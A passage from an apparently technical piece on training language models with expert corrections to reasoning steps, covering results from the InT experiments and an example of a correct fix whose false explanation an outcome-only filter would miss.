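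An expert may replace a failed calculation with a theorem that the model would never have thought of. The model can memorise the theorem without learning when to use it or how to continue from it. In the *InT* experiments, training on complete reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave an average of 21.2 on the four test sets, below the original model's 25.1. The model assigned these solutions a much lower probability than its own writing. The one-step replacements in *InT* were usually under 200 tokens in solutions of about 7,000, so nearly all the text the model learned from was its own. Lai and colleagues also found that corrected steps written by the model being trained worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4.

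This suggests that experts should make the smallest repair that works. They could also write only the diagnosis and let the policy write the new step from it, much as the model in *InT* did with the reference solution. The team would then keep the new step only if a continuation from it succeeds.

Suppose an expert correctly changes the number of lunches from 24 to 27 but explains that the extra three are for people from the local shops, when they are for the teachers. The replacement step and the final answer of $15.00 are both right, so a filter that checks only results will accept the correction. The false explanation does no harm if training uses only the replacement step. But a model that learns to write critiques from this example may count shops instead of teachers. If it did, it would order 29 lunches for a trip with three teachers and five shops.

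Another expert can catch this by checking the explanation against the problem, which doesn't mention anyone from the shops joining the trip. Changing the number of shops and reapplying the explanation would also expose the mistake. Teams that train critics therefore need to check the explanation separately from the fix, as the meta-verifier does when it checks whether a reported problem is real.
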